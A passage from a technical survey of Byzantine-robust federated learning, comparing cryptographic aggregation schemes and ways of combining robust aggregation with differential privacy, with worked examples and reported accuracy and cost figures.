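| PriRoAgg | Sums of the chosen statistics | 40, as tested | $dn/K$ |

PriRoAgg splits each update into $K$ parts, with $K = 27$ in the test with 40 clients. Its figure also covers collusion between the server and the 12 Byzantine clients, which the other three exclude.

### Trusting a second server, a proof or a chip

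With two servers, clients don't have to compute on each other's shares. Each client splits every number into two random parts and sends one to each server. Client 4, for example, could send 412 to one server and 601 to the other. Their sum, 1,013, leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 1,000, which is the client's value in tenths. Each part looks random on its own, but two servers that collude can read every update. ELSA (2023), a well-known protocol of this kind, limits the length of each update rather than running a median or Krum, so it protects the model only as well as a length limit does.

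A second server does not by itself make the model robust. Hou and colleagues tested the filtering rule of another two-server system, EPPRFL, against backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79.5% to 50.5% under one attack and to 37.4% under another.

*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has each client compute its own FLTrust score. The client encrypts its weighted update and score, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it computed both correctly from its update and the public reference. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values, which it cannot decrypt. A second server holds the key and decrypts only the totals. The second server must not collude with the first or with any client.

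Fan, Zhu and colleagues report that ByzSFL is about 100 times faster than existing solutions. They say FLTrust can withstand more than 90% malicious clients, though their threat model assumes an honest majority. ByzSFL suits FLTrust because each score depends only on one client's update and a public reference. They say the software also supports Krum and the median but don't explain how. A client cannot compute either from its own update alone.

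*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* uses proofs to check the server's aggregation. The server receives every update in readable form, so clients have to trust it with their data. It scales the updates to equal length, averages them, drops those whose direction is too far from the average's, and combines the rest. It then publishes proofs that it followed these rules. The proofs don't reveal to other clients or the public what the updates contain, which ones the server dropped, or how many.

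Hiding the rejections gives attackers less feedback to adapt to, but it would not stop the attacker in *Stealth by Conformity*, who infers from the new model whether an update was rejected. The protocol assumes that at most half the clients are malicious. In the experiments, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes.

Another option is trusted hardware, which a system called SEAR uses, according to the same paper. The server's processor contains an enclave, an isolated area whose memory the machine's owner should not be able to read. Clients encrypt their updates for the enclave, which decrypts them, runs the robust rule and releases only the result. The rule runs on ordinary numbers, so sorting is practical, and the system tolerates as many Byzantine clients as the rule does. However, clients have to trust the chip's maker and the enclave's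 isolation, which researchers have repeatedly broken by observing timing and memory use.

### Giskard: a median by counting

Giskard, the system that Touat and colleagues introduced in June 2026, has no server. The clients compute a median together, without hidden comparisons between updates. They search for it by repeatedly counting how many clients hold a value at or below a public threshold. Each client compares its own value with the threshold in the clear and secret-shares the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the only computation on shares is a sum.

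Suppose the five clients search for the median of one weight between −2 and 2. Each client answers whether its own value is at or below a threshold. If at least three answer yes, the median is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it is above. Client 5 always answers yes because its value, −20, is below the whole search range.

| Threshold | Yes answers | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
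| 1 | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | 2 | 0.9375 to 1 |

The clients estimate the median as 0.97, the middle of the last range, while the true median is 1.0. Each further question would halve the range.

A Byzantine client could share 1,000 instead of 0 or 1, so the clients that receive the shares check each answer $b$ by computing $b(1-b)$, which is zero only when $b$ is 0 or 1. They replace any other answer with 0. An attacker can therefore change each count by at most one. In the example, the final result stays between 1.0 and 1.1, apart from rounding, whatever client 5 answers.

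The clients also add random noise to each count before revealing it, so the counts and the final median satisfy client-level differential privacy. Several clients contribute noise, and the total is large enough for this guarantee even if the dishonest ones add none.

#### Committees and the limit of one quarter

Giskard divides the work among small random committees of clients, arranged as a tree, because the traffic would be enormous if every client sent shares to every other client. Each client sends its answers to a committee at the bottom. That committee checks them, adds them up and passes fresh shares of the subtotal to the committee above. The committee at the top adds the noise, reveals the total and sends the next threshold down the tree.

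The method is secure only if fewer than a quarter of each committee's members are dishonest, so Giskard requires fewer than a quarter of all clients to be Byzantine. As the dishonest share of clients approaches a quarter, committees have to grow to keep the probability of drawing too many dishonest members low. For a probability of $2^{-40}$, a standard bound gives a committee of about 300 when 10% of clients are dishonest and about 3,800 when 20% are.

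#### What it costs

Touat and colleagues calculated traffic for up to a million participants by counting the messages their implementation would send, not by running a million machines. When 10% of clients are Byzantine, the busiest client handles 392 GB during ten counting steps with 1,000 participants and 1.99 TB with a million. Its traffic grows only about fivefold while the number of participants grows a thousandfold.

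The comparison system uses the same counting method but gives all the work to a single committee. With a million participants, the busiest committee member handles 722 times as much traffic as Giskard's busiest client when 1% of clients are Byzantine. When 20% are Byzantine, the ratio falls to about 14, and Giskard's busiest client handles 3.09 petabytes.

These figures are for the median of a single model weight. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so with 1,000 weights and 10% of clients Byzantine, the busiest client would transfer about 2 petabytes per round. At the 1 gigabit per second that the paper assumes, this would take about six months. Nearly 90% of the busiest client's traffic comes from generating the noise, so generating it with less traffic would help most. Giskard scales well with the number of clients, but it currently needs too much traffic for ordinary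 neural networks.

The noise is also hard to tolerate for large models, because the clients reveal a separate count for every weight and step, and the required noise grows with the square root of the number of counts. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 weights and ten steps per weight, the paper's formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2,300 on each count for a single round with $\varepsilon=10$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. That is small relative to a million clients but about a fifth of 11,850, the number of clients in the paper's largest accuracy test.

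#### How well the median protects the model

The accuracy tests used the same median without the cryptography. With 100 clients, 25 of them Byzantine, the median scored 97% on handwritten digits under a strong attack when honest clients held similar data. When about half the clients had mostly one digit, the median scored 18%, the trimmed mean 47% and a newer rule called CAF 97%. On CIFAR-10, the median scored 57% when the data was similar and 21% when it differed moderately. CAF did better on all of these tests, but it repeatedly analyses how the updates vary together, which Touat and colleagues think would take too much computation on shares.

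In the test with 11,850 clients, 24% of them Byzantine, Giskard scored about 91% on handwritten characters when the attackers reversed their updates. Under the strongest attack, Giskard scored 63.1%, while CAF with noise added by each client to its own update scored 16.0%. That comparison used $\varepsilon=100$, which makes the formal privacy guarantee almost meaningless.

### The result still reveals something

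A protocol can hide the computation but must reveal its result, which under Krum is one client's update. BREA reduces this leak by using Multi-Krum, which selects several updates. Clients can agree in advance on a minimum number of selected updates and refuse to send their totals if the server announces fewer. With 13 updates selected, the server still learns their exact sum, and Wilson's attack recovered recognisable images from the combined update of eight clients. Egger and Bitar's protocol can use Krum more safely because the update that Krum selects is already a mixture of $n-f$ clients' updates, or 28 when 12 of 40 clients are Byzantine.

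ByITFL can also expose a single client's update, even though the server learns only the aggregate. If only one client's update points in roughly the same direction as the server's reference update, that client gets nearly all the weight, and the aggregate is approximately its update scaled to the length of the reference. This could happen to a hospital if it is the only client whose patients resemble those in the server's dataset.

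The ByzSFL paper says that publishing the final model leaks no additional information. This is true only relative to the totals that the second server has already decrypted. BREA, ByITFL and PriRoAgg also release their results without noise, so none of them limits what a reader of the model can infer about a client. Giskard limits this inference by adding noise to the counts, but the noise reduces its robustness because the median search cannot distinguish a random error in a count from votes cast by additional attackers.

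## Combining robust aggregation with differential privacy

Cryptography can hide the clients' updates, but the finished model still reveals something about each client. Differential privacy limits this with noise, which either the clients add before sending their updates or a trusted server adds after aggregation. If the clients add the noise, the server receives only noisy updates, and nothing it computes from them can weaken the privacy guarantee. This holds even for Krum, but Krum then has to pick out bad updates despite the noise. If the server adds the noise, the robust rule compares noise-free updates, and the rule's sensitivity determines how much noise the server needs to add.

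### When clients add the noise

Suppose the honest clients in the five-client example add random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Instead of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the server might receive 3.1, −0.8, 0.2 and 2.6. A Byzantine client's update of −3 would have stood out from the original values, but it is harder to distinguish from the noisy ones. The trimmed mean is now 0.67, compared with 1.0 without noise. The $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee still holds, but it allows a squared error proportional to the variance of the honest updates, which the noise has raised from 0.022 to 2.6.

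Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, gave the first theoretical analysis of this conflict and concluded that the combination is impractical for large models. In their setting, each client averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ records, caps the length at $C$, and adds noise to each of the $d$ entries with standard deviation

$$s=\frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}.$$

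The noise vector's typical length, $s\sqrt d$, grows with the size of the model, while the gradient's length never exceeds $C$. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 weights, a batch of 50, $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise is about 250 times longer than the longest possible gradient. This $\varepsilon$ covers a single round, so a guarantee for the whole run would need even more noise.

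Guerraoui and colleagues then applied a known condition for robustness, which limits the honest updates' standard deviation to a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ updates lying closest together, has one of the loosest limits. Its multiple is $(n-f)/(\sqrt8 f)$, or 1.4 with four attackers among 20 clients, so each client would need batches of about 8,800 records. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million weights, Guerraoui and colleagues put the required batch size above 5,000 records. Unless batches are large enough, the share of Byzantine clients has to shrink as the model grows.

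Guerraoui and colleagues also tested a 69-weight model that recognises phishing websites, trained by 11 clients, five of them Byzantine. With batches of 50, training tolerated either the noise or the attack alone, but did noticeably worse under both. With batches of 500 it tolerated both, although batches of 10 were enough without either. They describe the conflict between privacy and robustness as hard to resolve in practice, rather than strictly impossible to resolve.

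Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), including four of the 2021 paper's five authors, treat the claim as a conjecture in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They point out that the 2021 analysis relied on a criterion that is sufficient for training to succeed but stricter than necessary, so failing to meet it does not show that training fails.

The criterion also applies to each round separately, although noise averages out over many rounds. In the newer paper's algorithm, Safe-DSHB, each client sends momentum, a running average of its noisy gradients. If each new gradient gets a weight of 1% in that average, the noise in what the client sends shrinks by a factor of about 14, as it would with a batch 14 times larger. Averaging mostly preserves the honest clients' signal, because the true gradient changes slowly from round to round.

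### The three-way trade-off

Allouah and colleagues require that everything an honest client sends during the whole run satisfies record-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy. They measure error by how far the trained model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. With $m$ records per client, they prove that the worst-case error of any robust algorithm is at least of order

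$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2}+\frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2}+\frac{f\,G^2}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term with $d$ is the cost of privacy alone. It falls quickly as clients hold more records, because one record then matters less in each client's average. The term with $G^2$ is the cost of robustness alone, the same limit that heterogeneity imposes without any noise. The middle term is the extra cost of having both.

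The proof of the middle term places one client's data between two opposing groups of other clients. A robust algorithm has to be accurate for every group of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest group, so its output has to track the middle client's data. Anyone who reads the output can estimate that client's average with an error of about $(n-f)/(f+1)$ times the algorithm's own error. But differential privacy prevents anyone from estimating that average with an error much below $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$, which puts a lower bound on the algorithm's error too.

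Dividing the middle term by the privacy term gives $f/d$, which is tiny for any neural network. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, 1,000 records per client, a model with 1,663,370 weights, and $\varepsilon=1$, the privacy term is 0.083 and the middle term is 0.0000002, so the attackers add almost nothing to the error caused by privacy.

This holds only if the server uses a rule suited to noise in many dimensions. For the median and the geometric median, the known analysis multiplies the middle term by $d$, which makes it $f$ times the privacy term instead of $f/d$ times. In the example, the middle term becomes 0.33, and its sum with the privacy term rises from 0.083 to 0.42. To offset this fivefold increase, each client would need about 2.2 times as many records or have to accept an $\varepsilon$ 2.2 times larger.

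The factor $d$ comes from measuring the total spread of the updates. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each of a million weights puts honest updates about 1,000 from their centre. If four attackers all shift their updates by the same vector of length 1,000, they are no further from the centre than honest clients, and the shift on each weight can be a single standard deviation, as in "A Little Is Enough". But honest updates differ by only about 1 in any one direction fixed in advance, so the attackers' updates stand out by 1,000 along their shared direction.

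Allouah and colleagues' rule, SMEA, searches for such directions by computing, for every possible group of $n-f$ updates, the direction in which the group varies most. It then averages the group whose variance in that direction is smallest. Its error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. Checking every group takes a lot of computation, since there are 4,845 groups with four attackers among 20 clients and about 17 trillion with ten among 100.

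The proof of the lower bound requires $\varepsilon\le 1/\bigl(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}\bigr)$, which is about 0.015 for 20 clients with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove this restriction but give a slightly weaker bound.

### Sending corrections instead of gradients

The analysis of Safe-DSHB assumes that no gradient is longer than $C$, which fails even for simple quadratic losses. If gradients are longer, clipping them to length $C$ distorts training. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its algorithm, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, the server keeps a running estimate of each client's gradient, and the clients send corrections to these estimates.

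1. The client averages its recent gradients into a momentum vector.
2. It subtracts its own running estimate, shortens the difference to a cap, adds noise and sends the result.
3. The server moves its estimate for that client by a small fraction of the correction, 1% in the tests.
4. It applies a robust rule to the estimates of all clients and updates the model.

Ordinary clipping with a cap of 1 would shorten a gradient of length 5 to length 1 in every round. Here the corrections add up, so the estimate can reach 5 after about 500 rounds. Adding only a small fraction of each correction also limits how much of each round's noise enters the estimate.

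Islamov and colleagues bound the gradient of the trained model by an expression with three parts. Ignoring constants, these are $\sqrt d/(\sqrt{n-f}\,\varepsilon)$ for privacy, $\sqrt{f/n}$ for robustness and $\sqrt{fd/n}/\varepsilon$ for the combination of the two. The combined part contains $\sqrt d$, while the combined term in the 2023 lower bound does not depend on $d$, although they call their analysis essentially tight because it resembles that lower bound. With 20 honest and five Byzantine clients, their combined part is about twice the privacy part. It is this large because the analysis allows any rule that satisfies the ordinary $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee.

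They trained small networks on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, plus Byzantine clients that sent the honest clients' average multiplied by −10. At record-level $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 23, their algorithm matched or beat Safe-DSHB and a simpler baseline in every setting. When the attackers flipped labels, every method did worse with more attackers, but their algorithm usually still did best.

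A variant adds less noise because each round uses only a random sample of a client's records, which better hides any one record. Islamov and colleagues tested it at $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 3. With ten label-flipping attackers and a fully connected network, it clearly beat both baselines at 0.3 and above but did worse than both at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they found no significant difference. They have not proved that this variant converges.

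The stated privacy levels also make the algorithms' protection look stronger than it is. In the main tests, $\delta$ was 0.0004 and each honest client held about 3,000 images. At those values, the definition of differential privacy allows a procedure that publishes one random image from each client. The stated $\varepsilon$ covers a single run, but Islamov and colleagues tried 30 combinations of learning rate and cap on the same data. They note that this tuning uses the same privacy budget for every method, so it does not bias the comparison.

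### When a trusted server adds the noise

With a trusted server, robustness and privacy can help each other. Dwork and Lei observed in 2009 that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones, since neither should depend heavily on one input. Asi and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues turned this observation into a general method for converting robust estimators into private ones. Both groups' conversions pick an output according to how many inputs would have to change to produce it.

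Georgiev and Hopkins proved in 2022 that a private algorithm that is accurate with very high probability is automatically robust. Suppose an algorithm satisfies client-level differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$. Replacing one client's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, so replacing the data of 50 clients changes it by a factor of at most $e^{5}$, or about 148. If the algorithm fails once in a million runs on honest data, it fails at most about once in 6,700 runs when an attacker controls 50 clients. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor would be $e^{50}$, which is too large for the argument to give a useful bound.

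These results mostly assume that all honest inputs come from one distribution. Xiang and colleagues (November 2026) prove what happens when clients' data differ. For any algorithm with client-level differential privacy, the squared length of the honest clients' gradient at the final model is, in the worst case, at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2+\left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

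The number of records per client does not appear, because a client might hold many copies of one record, in which case hiding the client is as hard as hiding that record.

The factor $1+f/n$ comes from adding two lower bounds, one for privacy alone and one, $f/n$ times as large, for privacy and attackers together. Because $f<n/2$, the factor lies between 1 and 1.5. The theorem omits constants, so a factor this small cannot by itself show that attackers increase the error due to privacy. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results for a single distribution. Differences between clients' data mainly add the familiar error term $(f/n)G^2$, which remains even if the server is fully trusted.

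If 250 of 1,000 clients are Byzantine, $\delta=10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, the privacy term exceeds the robustness term once the model has more than about 12,000 weights, again ignoring constants.

Xiang and colleagues match this bound for strongly convex losses, up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss.

- The constants grow as attackers approach half the clients, because the trimmed mean becomes more sensitive. When two fifths of clients are Byzantine, its noise has 25 times the variance of the plain average's.
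- The achievable error depends on the cap $C$, while the lower bound depends on the heterogeneity $G$. If honest gradients are long but nearly identical, $G$ is close to zero and the server still has to add noise in proportion to $C$.

### ByzULDP and server-side momentum

The ByzULDP algorithm reaches this bound. Each client caps its gradient at $C$ and sends a running average of its gradients, $m_i$. The server then takes four steps in round $t$.

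1. It mixes every client's message with the noisy aggregate it published in the previous round, $\tilde R^{t-1}$, to get $M_i=\beta \tilde R^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,m_i$.
2. It computes the trimmed mean of the mixtures.
3. It adds noise to the result, which becomes $\tilde R^{t}$.
4. It uses $\tilde R^{t}$ to update the model.

Mixing each client's value with the last published aggregate reduces sensitivity. Suppose that aggregate was 1.0 and its weight in the mix is $\beta=0.85$, as in the experiments. The five clients' values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −20 become 0.985, 1.0, 1.015, 1.045 and −2.15, and the trimmed mean is still 1.0. If the client that sent 1.0 now sends 1.3, the trimmed mean rises to 1.015. Without mixing, it would rise to 1.1. One client's influence in a round is 15% of what it was, so the server needs only 15% as much noise. Mixing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because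 the last aggregate is already public.

For 1,000 clients with 250 attackers, 800 rounds and $\varepsilon=8$, the noise on each weight drops from $0.12C$ to $0.018C$. Some noise from earlier rounds stays in the running aggregate, which brings the total per weight to about $0.035C$. The network in the experiments had 26,010 weights, so the noise vector is about $5.6C$ long instead of $20C$. This is still longer than any honest update. Training works only because the noise changes direction from round to round.

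Xiang and colleagues argue that the algorithm needs the mixing step to converge. To keep the same total $\varepsilon$ over more rounds, the server has to add noise whose variance grows with the number of rounds $T$. Without mixing, their bound on the error also grows, for example with $T^{3/2}$ for a common choice of learning rate. The bound stays finite if $1-\beta$ is tied to the learning rate. A growing upper bound does not prove that the error itself grows, but in the experiments, turning off mixing lowered the accuracy of centred clipping by more than 30 points in the worst cases.

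Pulling all updates towards a common point cannot change which values the trimmed mean discards, although they also suggest that mixing helps the robust rule in this way. Moving and shrinking all inputs together moves and shrinks the trimmed mean in the same way, so ByzULDP gives exactly the same result as averaging the noisy aggregates of successive rounds. The benefit comes from this averaging over time, which dilutes both the noise and any attack whose direction varies.

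The experiments used 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine. Each client held images from only two of ten classes. The table shows percent accuracy on handwritten digits without privacy noise, first without server-side mixing and then with it. In the bit-flip attack, attackers reverse the honest average. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest client. In the inner-product attack, they send whichever multiple of the honest average does the most damage.

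| Attack | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | Geometric median | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 80.7 → 83.3 | 89.8 → 88.4 | 67.1 → 86.0 | 38.9 → 21.6 |
| Bit flip | 67.5 → 87.1 | 80.7 → 89.4 | 77.4 → 89.0 | 68.9 → 84.8 |
| Mimic | 70.1 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 90.0 | 40.5 → 79.2 | 19.3 → 59.6 |
| Inner product | 73.6 → 89.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 90.0 | 68.9 → 87.1 |

Without noise, centred clipping is the best rule under every attack, and with mixing the geometric median comes close to it under three of the four attacks. With client-level noise, the trimmed mean consistently beat the other rules, and within ByzULDP only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached a useful accuracy. The geometric median needs far too much noise because its sensitivity is high. Centred clipping did worse because Xiang and colleagues scaled its noise to a clipping radius much larger than $C$.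 Calculating the noise from the lower sensitivity limit of $2C/n$ described earlier might close the gap.

DP-BREM, Gu and colleagues' method, also relies on a trusted server and centred clipping, but protects single records. The server adds noise to the aggregated client momentum. Because each client's momentum is a running average, a record used once affects it for many rounds, so Gu and colleagues calculate the sensitivity of the momentum instead of a single gradient. On two handwriting datasets and CIFAR-10, DP-BREM was more accurate than the baselines at the same record-level privacy. Xiang and colleagues and Islamov and colleagues both object that its convergence analysis assumes all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

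### Noise that cancels between clients

Client-level privacy requires far more noise when clients do not trust the server. If each client adds its own independent noise, the privacy term has to be $n$ times as large as with a trusted server. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents an algorithm called CAFCOR that closes much of this gap.

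In CAFCOR, as in secure aggregation, each pair of clients uses a shared secret seed to generate random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates. Secure aggregation's masks make each update unreadable, but CAFCOR's shared noise is Gaussian with limited variance, so the server can still compare the noisy updates and apply a robust rule.

Each client also adds a little noise of its own. With 100 clients, a client's total noise is the sum of 100 terms of equal variance, one shared with each of the other 99 clients and one of its own. When the server averages the honest updates, the terms that honest clients share with each other cancel. If five clients are Byzantine, six of each honest client's terms remain, the five it shares with them and its own. The noise in the average therefore has 6% of the variance that independent noise would have left.

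The table compares the leading privacy terms in the proven error bounds for client-level privacy. The values omit constants and are relative to a trusted server with no attackers, which has a value of 1.

| Approach | In general | $n=100$, $f=5$ | $n=1{,}000$, $f=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzULDP, trusted server | $1+f/n$ | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| CAFCOR | $1+f$ | 6 | 251 |
| Independent client noise | $n$ | 100 | 1,000 |
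| CAFCOR's noise with the trimmed mean | $fn$ | 500 | 250,000 |

The trimmed mean is the best choice in ByzULDP but has the worst bound in CAFCOR because noise is added at different stages. ByzULDP's server trims noise-free updates and then adds noise, while CAFCOR's server trims updates that already contain noise in all $d$ entries.

CAFCOR therefore needs a rule like SMEA that is also fast. Its filter gives every update a weight of 1 and finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most. It reduces each update's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, so the furthest update's weight drops to zero. It repeats these steps until the total weight falls below $n-2f$, then returns the weighted mean from the pass where the variance along the chosen direction was smallest.

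In the five-client example without noise, the first mean is −3.14. The filter cuts the weight of the client that sent −20 to zero and leaves the other four weights between 0.93 and 0.94. The weighted mean is then 1.074, close to the honest average of 1.075. The next pass removes the client that sent 1.3 and takes the total weight below 3, so the filter stops and returns 1.074. The filter takes at most $2f$ passes, while SMEA has to check every group of clients.

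Allouah and colleagues tested CAFCOR by training a network of 431,080 weights for 30 rounds across 100 clients with similar data, under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. With five Byzantine clients, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits at client-level $\varepsilon=27.8$ and 72% on Fashion-MNIST at $\varepsilon=39.6$. Plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers reached the same accuracy. When each client added noise independently, plain averaging rarely exceeded 30%, even without attackers.

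Those figures assume that Byzantine clients do not share their seeds with the server. The theory then lets clients leave out their own noise, because the noise they share with a Byzantine client stays hidden. This protection is fragile because, if every client followed the protocol, all the noise would cancel in the sum and the server would learn the exact total of the clients' messages. When all five Byzantine clients collude with the server, the other clients need their own noise. Accuracy was then 8 points lower on handwritten digits, while the difference on Fashion-MNIST was negligible.

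The privacy levels are also weak. At $\varepsilon=27.8$, the definition allows a change in one client's data to make an outcome about a trillion times more likely. CAFCOR still outperforms independent noise at the same $\varepsilon$, but its tests do not show that it can train a useful model with a meaningful formal privacy guarantee.

In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, CAFCOR was among the strongest methods without privacy noise but fell behind ByzULDP once noise was added. They attribute the drop to CAFCOR's weaker error bound. However, the two methods do not offer the same protection, because ByzULDP's server reads every update.

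Gu and colleagues offer a cryptographic alternative, DP-BREM+, which keeps DP-BREM's accuracy without trusting the server with the data. It extends secure aggregation with proofs that each client's input is valid, and generates the noise through a protocol that prevents tampering. This works because centred clipping is a form of averaging, which secure aggregation can compute. DP-BREM+ protects only privacy against a malicious server, which could still ruin the model. Allouah and colleagues consider the cryptography computationally heavy.

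### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Who adds the noise | What the guarantee covers | Protected unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-DSHB, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Each client | Its messages to the server | One record |
| CAFCOR | Clients, mostly in cancelling pairs | Their messages to the server, while enough seeds stay secret | A client's whole dataset |
| DP-BREM | Trusted server | The published models | One record |
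| DP-BREM+ | A cryptographic protocol | The published models, with updates hidden from the server | One record |
| ByzULDP | Trusted server | Everything the server publishes | A client's whole dataset |

With ByzULDP or DP-BREM, the server can still run any of the reconstruction attacks on individual updates.

Researchers disagree about whether trusting the server is acceptable, even in the same industries. Xiang and colleagues argue that in healthcare and finance the server is a trusted intermediary with legal accountability, and that the threat comes from curious clients and outside auditors. In their 2023 paper, Allouah and colleagues argue that a trusted server may be unrealistic in the same two industries because the data needs protection at every stage of training.

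Values of $\varepsilon$ are directly comparable only when they protect the same unit of data. Byz-Clip21-SGD2M's $\varepsilon=3$ protects one image among a client's roughly 3,000, while CAFCOR's $\varepsilon=27.8$ covers the whole client. Extending Byz-Clip21-SGD2M's guarantee to the whole client one record at a time would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 9,000.

Client-level results also depend heavily on the number of clients. With a trusted server, the privacy term falls with the square of that number, so at the same $\varepsilon$ and share of attackers it is 2,500 times larger for 20 hospitals than for the 1,000 clients in ByzULDP's tests. Collecting more patient records at each hospital cannot make up for this, because in the worst case hiding a client's whole dataset takes the same amount of noise whatever its size.
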